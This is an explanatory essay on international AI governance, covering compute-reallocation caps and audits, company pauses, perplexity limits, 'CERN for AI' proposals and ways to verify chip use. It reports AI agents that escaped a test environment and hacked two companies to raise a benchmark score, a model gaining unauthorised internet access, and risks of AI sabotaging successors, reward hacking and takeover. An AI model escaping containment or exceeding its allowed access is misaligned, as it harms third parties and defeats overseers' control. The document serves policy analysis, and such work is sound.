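Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. A month later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the reverse order might be better in practice. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs and steal American methods. They believe the US government could require a slowdown immediately, with little preparation.

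The simplest proposal is a temporary stop, in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The next would let training resume but reserve, say, 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published code and results, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies could also be allowed to automate their own research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay any opportunity for an AI system to sabotage its successor.

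They think the best option in principle is a limit on risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors. Unlike a limit on compute, it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. But it would require more precise estimates than anyone can make. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would add up to more than 11% in a year. They recognise that estimates of risk are subjective, so a careless or malicious government could abuse such a rule more easily than a rule about chips.

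The proposal to divide up companies' compute became more concrete in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then cap the share that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. They illustrate the change with a made-up company:

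| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips and sells much more of what they produce, which should make the cap easier to accept than a halt.

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the longer version on the proposal's website, describes the audit. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long, and with which model and data. It converts its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs with the help of AI and human reviewers. Safety work that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, so the company can't escape the cap by relabelling its experiments. The company publishes the totals,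 perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about thirty projects chosen at random from those not classed as capabilities research. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would work against a company determined to cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge. A company could also run experiments on outside computers that its logs do not cover, or persuade itself that a borderline project does not count. They estimate that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than a 15% cap would allow. They propose legal penalties for false reports, first through the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's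 SB 53, and then, as soon as possible, through financial disclosures or direct regulation.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation shows why the delay is not longer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by about three-quarters, but the cap is a share of a growing total. If the company's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like raw compute worldwide, the time until it was again doing as much capabilities research as before would be

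t = ln(0.64 / 0.15) / ln(2.6) ≈ 1.5 years

Better algorithms would shorten this further. Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more lasting, either Plan A or a halt. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

The audits may matter more than the cap. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it could not count on its rivals to do the same. If audited figures showed that a company had moved its chips away from capabilities research, its rivals would have less reason to doubt its promise.

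### What the companies have said and done

AI companies have talked a great deal about slowing down since July 2026, and OpenAI has briefly stopped some of its work, but none of this binds a company to a slower pace.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

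A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", their letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace AI research in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The company hoped to contribute to work led by the government, but did not name a limit or a date.

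In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down at once. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the plan described in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents, and other companies should do the same. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

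Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down, and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw the essay as an attempt to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

The most concrete promises of that day were about access. An evaluator with full access to a company may discover that it is going too fast, but has no authority to stop it. However, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted the government to keep the most advanced chips from China, which would be an awkward way to begin negotiating a joint slowdown.

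OpenAI paused again soon afterwards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The pause is better evidence of willingness to slow down than any essay, because the company gave something up to do it. But it lasted less than two weeks, followed a specific failure, and ended when OpenAI chose.

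### A limit on how well models predict

Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, except that companies would set the limits themselves, without government inspection.

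A ceiling needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. If p(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over n fragments

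loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ) and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief, this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the right fragment rose from about 37% to 47%. That difference looks small for such a large change in ability, so negotiators would have to set limits to the second or third decimal place.

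Better algorithms gradually make a compute cap less effective, but a limit on perplexity would still apply to stronger models because they generally have a lower loss. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, though perhaps not quite the right measure for pacing. Developers can also forecast the loss before a training run.

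On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss does not capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing software. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because OpenAI gave o1 much more of this later training.

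A cap on loss alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous approach. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since a model trained to maximise rewards may learn to exploit loopholes in its tasks. But Pachocki's version allows other measurements alongside loss, and a limit that combined loss with tests of the finished model would be harder to evade.

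The companies' scores also cannot be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the laboratories. These evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret set of texts and publish the scores on a single scale, but under a voluntary agreement they could not stop a company that exceeded the limit.

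## The case for shared safety research and joint laboratories

Rival AI companies or governments could develop a common test for AI models without agreeing on any limit. Much of the appeal of a shared project is that nobody has to stop training or hand over chips. Such proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could afford alone. The name covers at least three different projects, and an argument that supports one may not support another.

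### Three projects under one name

The most modest proposal is a safety research institute. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank, describes one that would study AI systems instead of building them. It would produce benchmarks for how reliably models behave, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. Member governments would own the institute, and anyone could use its results. Companies would still own the models it studied, so it would need their permission, or a law, to examine them.

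A public frontier laboratory would train its own models. The member governments would own them and decide whether to publish the weights, license them to companies or keep them in-house. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the same name for a merger of companies and countries into one project far ahead of all others. Such a project is closer to the monopolies discussed earlier.

A research facility would provide computing time, much as CERN provides particle beams. Governments would own the machines, and visiting researchers would presumably keep their discoveries. The results might be a new battery material or a better weather forecast, with no bearing on AI safety. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* uses "CERN for AI" in this sense to describe the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a European Union scheme to help scientists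 develop AI tools for their research.

Because different projects share the name "CERN for AI", it is easy to promise one and deliver another. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, objected that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on using AI in science and academia. They wanted a more ambitious project aimed at advanced AI itself.

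### Why rivals might share safety research

Suppose a reliable test for hidden aims in AI models would cost $300 million to develop, and would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $500 million to them together. If n developers each gain b from a project that costs c, they need to share the cost whenever

b < c < nb

Chatham House reports the argument that, for this kind of reason, private companies may produce too few safety tools. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, adds that companies mostly copy one another because an unusual approach to making AI trustworthy might well fail. If the common approach has a flaw, they will all fail. A public institute could instead run three to ten programmes on neglected ideas, such as systems with mathematical limits on their behaviour. Neither work estimates how much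 companies already spend on safety, so it is hard to tell how large the shortfall is.

States can also gain from making a rival safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. A method that stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might be similar. The United States would lose little if Chinese developers used it, and could benefit, since a system that escaped in China could reach American computers within seconds.

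A research partnership may also build trust with little risk, because either side can leave at any time. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which gave rival armed forces a routine way of dealing with each other. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so such trust doesn't always last.

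Scientific contact doesn't necessarily lead to political trust. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

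### Which research is safest to share

These examples come from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, who looked for safety research that rivals could do together without harming their own security. They assessed four areas of research for the risk that cooperation would advance the most capable AI worldwide, help one rival's AI more than another's, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

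| Area | Advances AI generally? | Helps a rival's AI? | Reveals secrets? | Allows sabotage or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Mostly unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and site security | Possibly, through hidden flaws |
| Protocols and standards | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may bend standards |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly | Possibly, but partners might notice | Possibly, about national systems | Yes, especially with shared compute |
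| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Yes, if they share ways to draw out abilities | Yes, on topics such as cyberattacks | Possibly, if partners get access to models |

Verification methods are well suited to joint research because they check claims already made. If a Chinese company declares that it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, American engineers would learn almost nothing about training a better one by confirming the number. An inspector might still notice how the company guards its building, and a government that helped design the verification equipment might leave in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying anyone who finds a flaw. They also expect each government to trust the equipment more readily if its own engineers helped design it.

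Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what all the parties already know, so there is little to steal. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, have cooperated on an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

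Evaluations are riskier because testers have to find the limits of what a model can do. Language models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A partner who learned a similar trick during a joint test of dangerous abilities could use it in its own work. The risk with shared computing clusters is simpler, since partners could use them to train a dangerous model as well as to study one.

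The criteria cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and they favour work that reveals little about how to build AI. Verification research would help governments enforce a halt or a slowdown, but it would leave alignment unsolved, because confirming how much compute a company used does not make its model honest. Evaluating systems for monitoring and controlling AI is a useful middle ground. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could do this at less risk than testing the AI models directly. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would rely on such systems in the 2030s to contain AI that nobody yet fully trusted.

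### An institute for democracies

Joint institutions would go further than single research projects, but the most detailed designs are for allies rather than rivals. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, set out Stanford University's design for a Multilateral AI Research Institute in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. An American university would host the institute, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, would pay to start it. The institute would have its own laboratory for research on AI and its governance, and would run fellowships and conferences.

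Foreign governments would contribute money, hardware, data or staff according to their means. Their representatives would set the broad direction and decide whether to admit new members, under a chair whom the United States would probably choose. Independent academics would select the projects, so that governments could not pick the ones that suited them. Most research would probably be unclassified, which would make it easier for foreigners to take part. The paper names nine countries the United States could approach, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany. China is not among them, and the institute is partly meant to show that technology built around democratic values can be as powerful and profitable as technology that undermines them, so it would not build trust between the main rivals.

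Zhang and colleagues give no total budget. They would first fund their proposed institute through the same kind of agreement that funds the foundation's national AI institutes, which each receive up to $4 million a year. It might later become a federally funded research centre with a much larger budget. SLAC, a Stanford physics laboratory with that status, received $1.73 billion over five years.

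### A European laboratory

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The laboratory would train large models, develop applications, design hardware and study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to basic research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This gives safety research some protection, but up to three-quarters of that spending could go to building and using more capable systems.

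A board of national political representatives would control the laboratory's strategy, with advice from two independent panels of experts. Managers would make the daily decisions. The Centre prefers open political control to a board of supposedly neutral scientists, because it expects governments to influence the laboratory anyway. Major decisions could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders. The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work.

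The laboratory would publish its early models freely. Once a model became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies, and in extreme cases it would keep the weights and sell only access. The Centre would set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that lets the EU, governments and companies fund research together. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has this form and began operating ten months after it was proposed. It then struggled to recruit, and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

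Juijn and colleagues had worked out the costs in 2024:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The money would buy 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each with two processors faster than an H100. On the assumptions used earlier, together they could match GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run in under three months. The hardware target was therefore realistic for 2026, at least for a single run, but a leading company also needs compute for many experiments and for its customers.

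### A partnership of bridge powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the case mostly in terms of independence. It defines "bridge powers" as countries with substantial talent, data and compute that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. If these countries buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can read sensitive data, withhold the best models or cut off service. If they don't, their economies and armed forces fall behind. Free models only partly solve this problem, because governments may forbid the release of future models that could help with attacks.

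The partnership would have a few central sites, and its members would share the costs and the rights to its models. Countries could contribute money, compute, data or people, perhaps in proportion to the access they wanted. Member governments would oversee appointed leaders who could act quickly without unanimous consent. The founding members, whom Abecassis and colleagues do not name, would decide whether to license the models, publish them or run them centrally.

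Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope that many would "come home" for a well-paid project with a public purpose. The 87 include people who left long ago and have careers and families in California, so the figure probably overstates how many would return. The partnership would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies, and would depend on the United States until it had an alternative.

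They estimate that the necessary infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, but don't give a full budget. They project that the cost of a single leading computing cluster will rise from $5.7 billion in 2026 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and that of a single training run from $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion. They warn that these numbers are unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

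### How the budgets compare

American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. At that rate, the American companies would spend the equivalent of a national AI institute's yearly grant, $4 million, every seven minutes. The European plan averages €10–12 billion a year, roughly 4% of the American total. The gap has probably widened since, given how quickly the world's stock of compute has grown.

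These totals cover many companies, so they make a joint laboratory look smaller than it would be. The European plan would spend about €25 billion on data centres, more than the projected hardware cost of the world's leading cluster in 2028. That would be enough to reach the frontier once but not to stay there, because AI chips last about four years on average and the leading companies keep building larger clusters.

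A safety institute could do useful work for far less money than the European and bridge-power projects, whose budgets are so large mainly because both would train competitive models. It could write a test for deception or design a tamper-proof seal for a chip without owning a frontier cluster, and study some questions on older or smaller models.

### What Europe has paid for

European governments have adopted the language of these plans more than their scale. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €50 billion for AI, which Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) presented as fulfilling the promise of a CERN for AI. The pledge was for developing and applying AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with a joint laboratory.

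RAISE, the scheme for scientists, is a network of existing institutions with €107 million in funding, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. That is about one three-hundredth of the cost of the laboratory Juijn and colleagues proposed.

The EU is also supporting one frontier model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition in February, and in June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the consortium's open-source model will have more than 400 billion parameters (adjustable values) and work in all 24 official EU languages. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

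This is little compute for a frontier model. EuroHPC's machines held about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, and the German supercomputer Jupiter has since added 24,000. A 2.5% share of the combined total would be 1,400 chips. If each performed like an H100 at 40% of its peak, they could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Newer machines would add compute, but the total would have to grow about fiftyfold to match that estimate.

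SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, is leading a European programme that deliberately backs several teams instead of a single laboratory. The agency's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* offers up to ten teams as much as €25 million each, drops some after every round, and plans to help up to three raise as much as €1 billion apiece. If it works, Europe will have several new competing labs.

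The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of using CERN's name for programmes that fall far short of a real research centre. The complaint seems fair for frontier models. None of these programmes gives a group of governments joint control of a frontier laboratory, and none is mainly about safety. National AI safety institutes collaborate on safety work on a more modest scale. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024, and a wider network of institutes has run a joint trial using British and Singaporean testing software.

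### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, made language models easier to control and also much more useful. A joint safety institute that invented a similar technique might speed up the race to build more capable AI.

A sensible institute would therefore favour work that companies have little reason to do. If a technique makes a product better, someone will probably pay for it anyway, and public money will speed it up only slightly. A method for verifying what a data centre has been used for doesn't improve a company's products, so companies are likely to neglect it. This reply works for an institute that can choose its projects, but not for a public frontier laboratory, which would set out to make more capable models.

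Both kinds of institution risk leaks. To test a company's best model thoroughly, outside researchers might need a copy, and each copy gives thieves another target. Chatham House suggests that some interpretability research could avoid this problem by using older models. The Centre for Future Generations would keep sensitive projects in secure buildings with their own staff. Brundage would develop secure chips and data centres before countries pooled any knowledge about making AI more capable, and might divide the most valuable secrets among different teams. Dividing them would limit what a single spy could steal, but would also make it harder for outsiders, or for the other members, to know what the project was doing.

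### Would a new laboratory slow the race?

A non-exclusive laboratory lets every existing company continue as before. If it stays a generation behind, the leaders can ignore it. If it catches up, they have another rival and even less time for testing. Critics of a European laboratory conclude that the politically realistic version, a new organisation trying to catch up, would do little for safety. They think merging the leading companies during a pause might help, but see almost no chance of that happening.

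Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible public laboratory could attract researchers who dislike working for secretive companies, and that companies might have to behave better to keep their staff. They also expect a partnership with strong models to have more influence over international rules. Both effects are possible, but the first depends on researchers accepting slower progress or lower pay on principle. The second would help only if the member governments used their influence to demand caution, but their stated reasons for building the laboratory include growth and military strength.

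A laboratory could do more good by inventing a safety method that everyone else adopted. Companies would probably adopt a cheap method without being told to, but an expensive one would run into the same problem as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause. Someone would have to make it compulsory, which a laboratory has no power to do.

A joint laboratory would concentrate less power than a single controller. It would not decide who else may have chips, so its members could not silence a newspaper by refusing it compute. Abecassis and colleagues also expect members with different interests to find it harder to agree to withhold technology from everyone else. These advantages would shrink if the laboratory built a system far ahead of all others. The Centre for Future Generations wants the members to agree in advance which abilities would trigger stricter oversight, so that they don't have to invent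 the rules during a crisis.

### Is CERN the right model?

CERN succeeded partly because its work had little military or commercial value. Seifert recounts that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who had avoided nuclear fission research during the war, turned down a post in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him. He and his colleagues wanted open science that would keep talented people in Europe. Frontier AI companies guard their training methods as trade secrets, and a public laboratory would have to keep some secrets too.

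CERN also had machines that physicists could find nowhere else. A public AI institute would probably have less compute than the companies it studied, and would depend on them for information about the newest models. Chatham House worries that moving safety researchers to such an institute could take them away from where they would notice problems first. A law requiring companies to share safety information, as in aerospace, would help, but a laboratory could not impose that requirement itself.

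Some of CERN's features would still be useful. Each member state has one vote, so the largest contributor can't give orders, and the council suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Speed is a bigger worry, since the Large Hadron Collider took about a decade to build. AI data centres are easier to expand because operators can add chips in batches, but international projects can be slow even when the decisions are simpler. ITER, a fusion reactor project whose members include several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it.

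### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some critics would rather have an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They believe the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will. They want governments to agree first on red lines (things no AI developer may do) and then create a body to check compliance. Discussing a laboratory, they argue, would take time and attention that officials could spend on a treaty.

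The idea has some industry support. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called for an international body modelled on the IAEA. The critics also cite the agreements to protect the ozone layer. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985, on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and on tighter limits as the science improved.

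The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now verifies. An institution can therefore come before the main agreement and make it easier to reach.

If the aim is safety, the critics are probably right to object to a European laboratory that trains frontier models, which would cost tens of billions and leave the most dangerous projects untouched. Their argument is much weaker against shared research on verification, because inspectors need instruments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 their scientists took measurements at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

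An inspectorate also can't discover how to align superintelligence. If governments enforced a halt perfectly but nobody did alignment research, they would never meet the conditions for ending the halt. Governments could concentrate on enforcement if they expected companies to solve alignment by themselves. Otherwise they would need both an inspectorate and a research programme, though the programme could begin with a safety institute costing far less than a frontier laboratory.

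## Whether breaches could be detected

An inspectorate can enforce an agreement only if its inspectors can find violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that a state's willingness to sign may also depend on whether violations can be found. How much inspectors have to find depends heavily on the agreement's terms.

A single controller mainly has to know where the chips are, because it cannot ration chips it has not located. A halt lets owners keep their chips, so inspectors have to check that nobody is using them to train a forbidden model. They also have to look for banned research, which could make dangerous training possible on fewer chips. A slowdown permits training and research, so inspectors have to measure the pace, for example by checking how much compute a company uses to make its models more capable. Countries that only share safety research have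 to check almost nothing about one another's AI, because none has promised to limit its development.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling chips. They find that the proposals concentrate on supervising known data centres and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. Two of the eight include no method for finding them. They expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require fewer chips.

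### Following the chips

Inspectors would probably start with sales records. New chips are easier to track than those already in use, because so few companies make them. A 2023 article in *Asterisk* magazine proposed a registry based on the identification numbers that manufacturers already put on advanced chips. The registry would name each chip's owner, record every sale, and note when a chip broke or went out of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms, considers a registry achievable in the near term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

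If tracking works, no new chips can reach a hidden site, and the ones already there gradually wear out. The main difficulty is therefore accounting for the chips that companies sold before the agreement began. Using company reports and analysts' estimates, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

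Governments could identify chip owners better than Epoch AI by demanding invoices, but they could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the cloud companies that rent them out and does not estimate which country the chips are in. When Epoch looked for the buildings that house the chips, it identified large sites holding only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was not trying to find small sites.

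Smuggling is a further problem because sales records show only the first buyer, who may pass the chips on. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in breach of American rules. At MIRI's figure of about $31,000 per H100, that would be about 5,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch's totals for China exclude smuggled chips.

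These figures come from a period when China had no reason to help enforce American export rules. An agreement that both governments wanted would make smuggling harder. But it would not recover chips already smuggled in, and a government that planned to cheat could leave those out of its declaration.

### Satellites and electricity

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that much cooling on such a small building is noticeable from above. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four below. The sample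 was very small, but smaller sites are clearly harder to recognise because their cooling is less distinctive. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of cooling a hospital or hotel has, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

Electricity records are less useful for identifying smaller data centres. AI data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an error rate for detecting AI training from power use alone.

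Any country with satellites can photograph another's territory without permission. But getting electricity records usually requires the utility's help, which a suspected state could refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on building permits and company statements, to be combined with other evidence.

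All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might conceal a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that hiding one with 100,000 would be difficult but cannot be ruled out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power, and warn that a state might be able to generate that much covertly. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than academic researchers can, but how much more is secret.

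### Inside a known data centre

Once a site is known, inspectors can go in and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now. But inspections take many people, and a visit shows only what is happening that day.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes continuous inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of chip activity. They could use AI to search this material for possible violations. The essay argues that most companies already collect these data, so a slowdown can begin without new technology.

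Sceptics reply that governments will not let a rival read their companies' secrets, and that tools for checking compliance without revealing secrets are not yet robust against a state. AI Frontiers answers that the secrets are poorly protected anyway, since employees change jobs and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is plausible for training methods, but a government might still object to letting its rival's inspectors in. Inspectors at companies also can't see undeclared government laboratories, so AI Frontiers would combine inspections with chip counts, satellite images and electricity data.

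Enforcing a halt on training that lets companies keep serving customers requires telling training from inference. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large amounts of data, which produces a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software trained on such patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise training.

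Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden training, and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the forbidden jobs and 495 of the permitted ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. That is tolerable if an inspector can examine each flagged job, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for accusing another government.

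Governments could instead refit some data centres so that large groups of chips cannot exchange data quickly. The chips could still run trained models for customers but would be badly suited to training a large one. Limits built into the surrounding equipment could be ready fairly soon, but those built into the chips themselves remain speculative.

To check training that a company has declared, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The company would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used next. An inspector would choose stretches of the run at random and redo them on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. If a fraction f of the stretches were false and the inspector checked k of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

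P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

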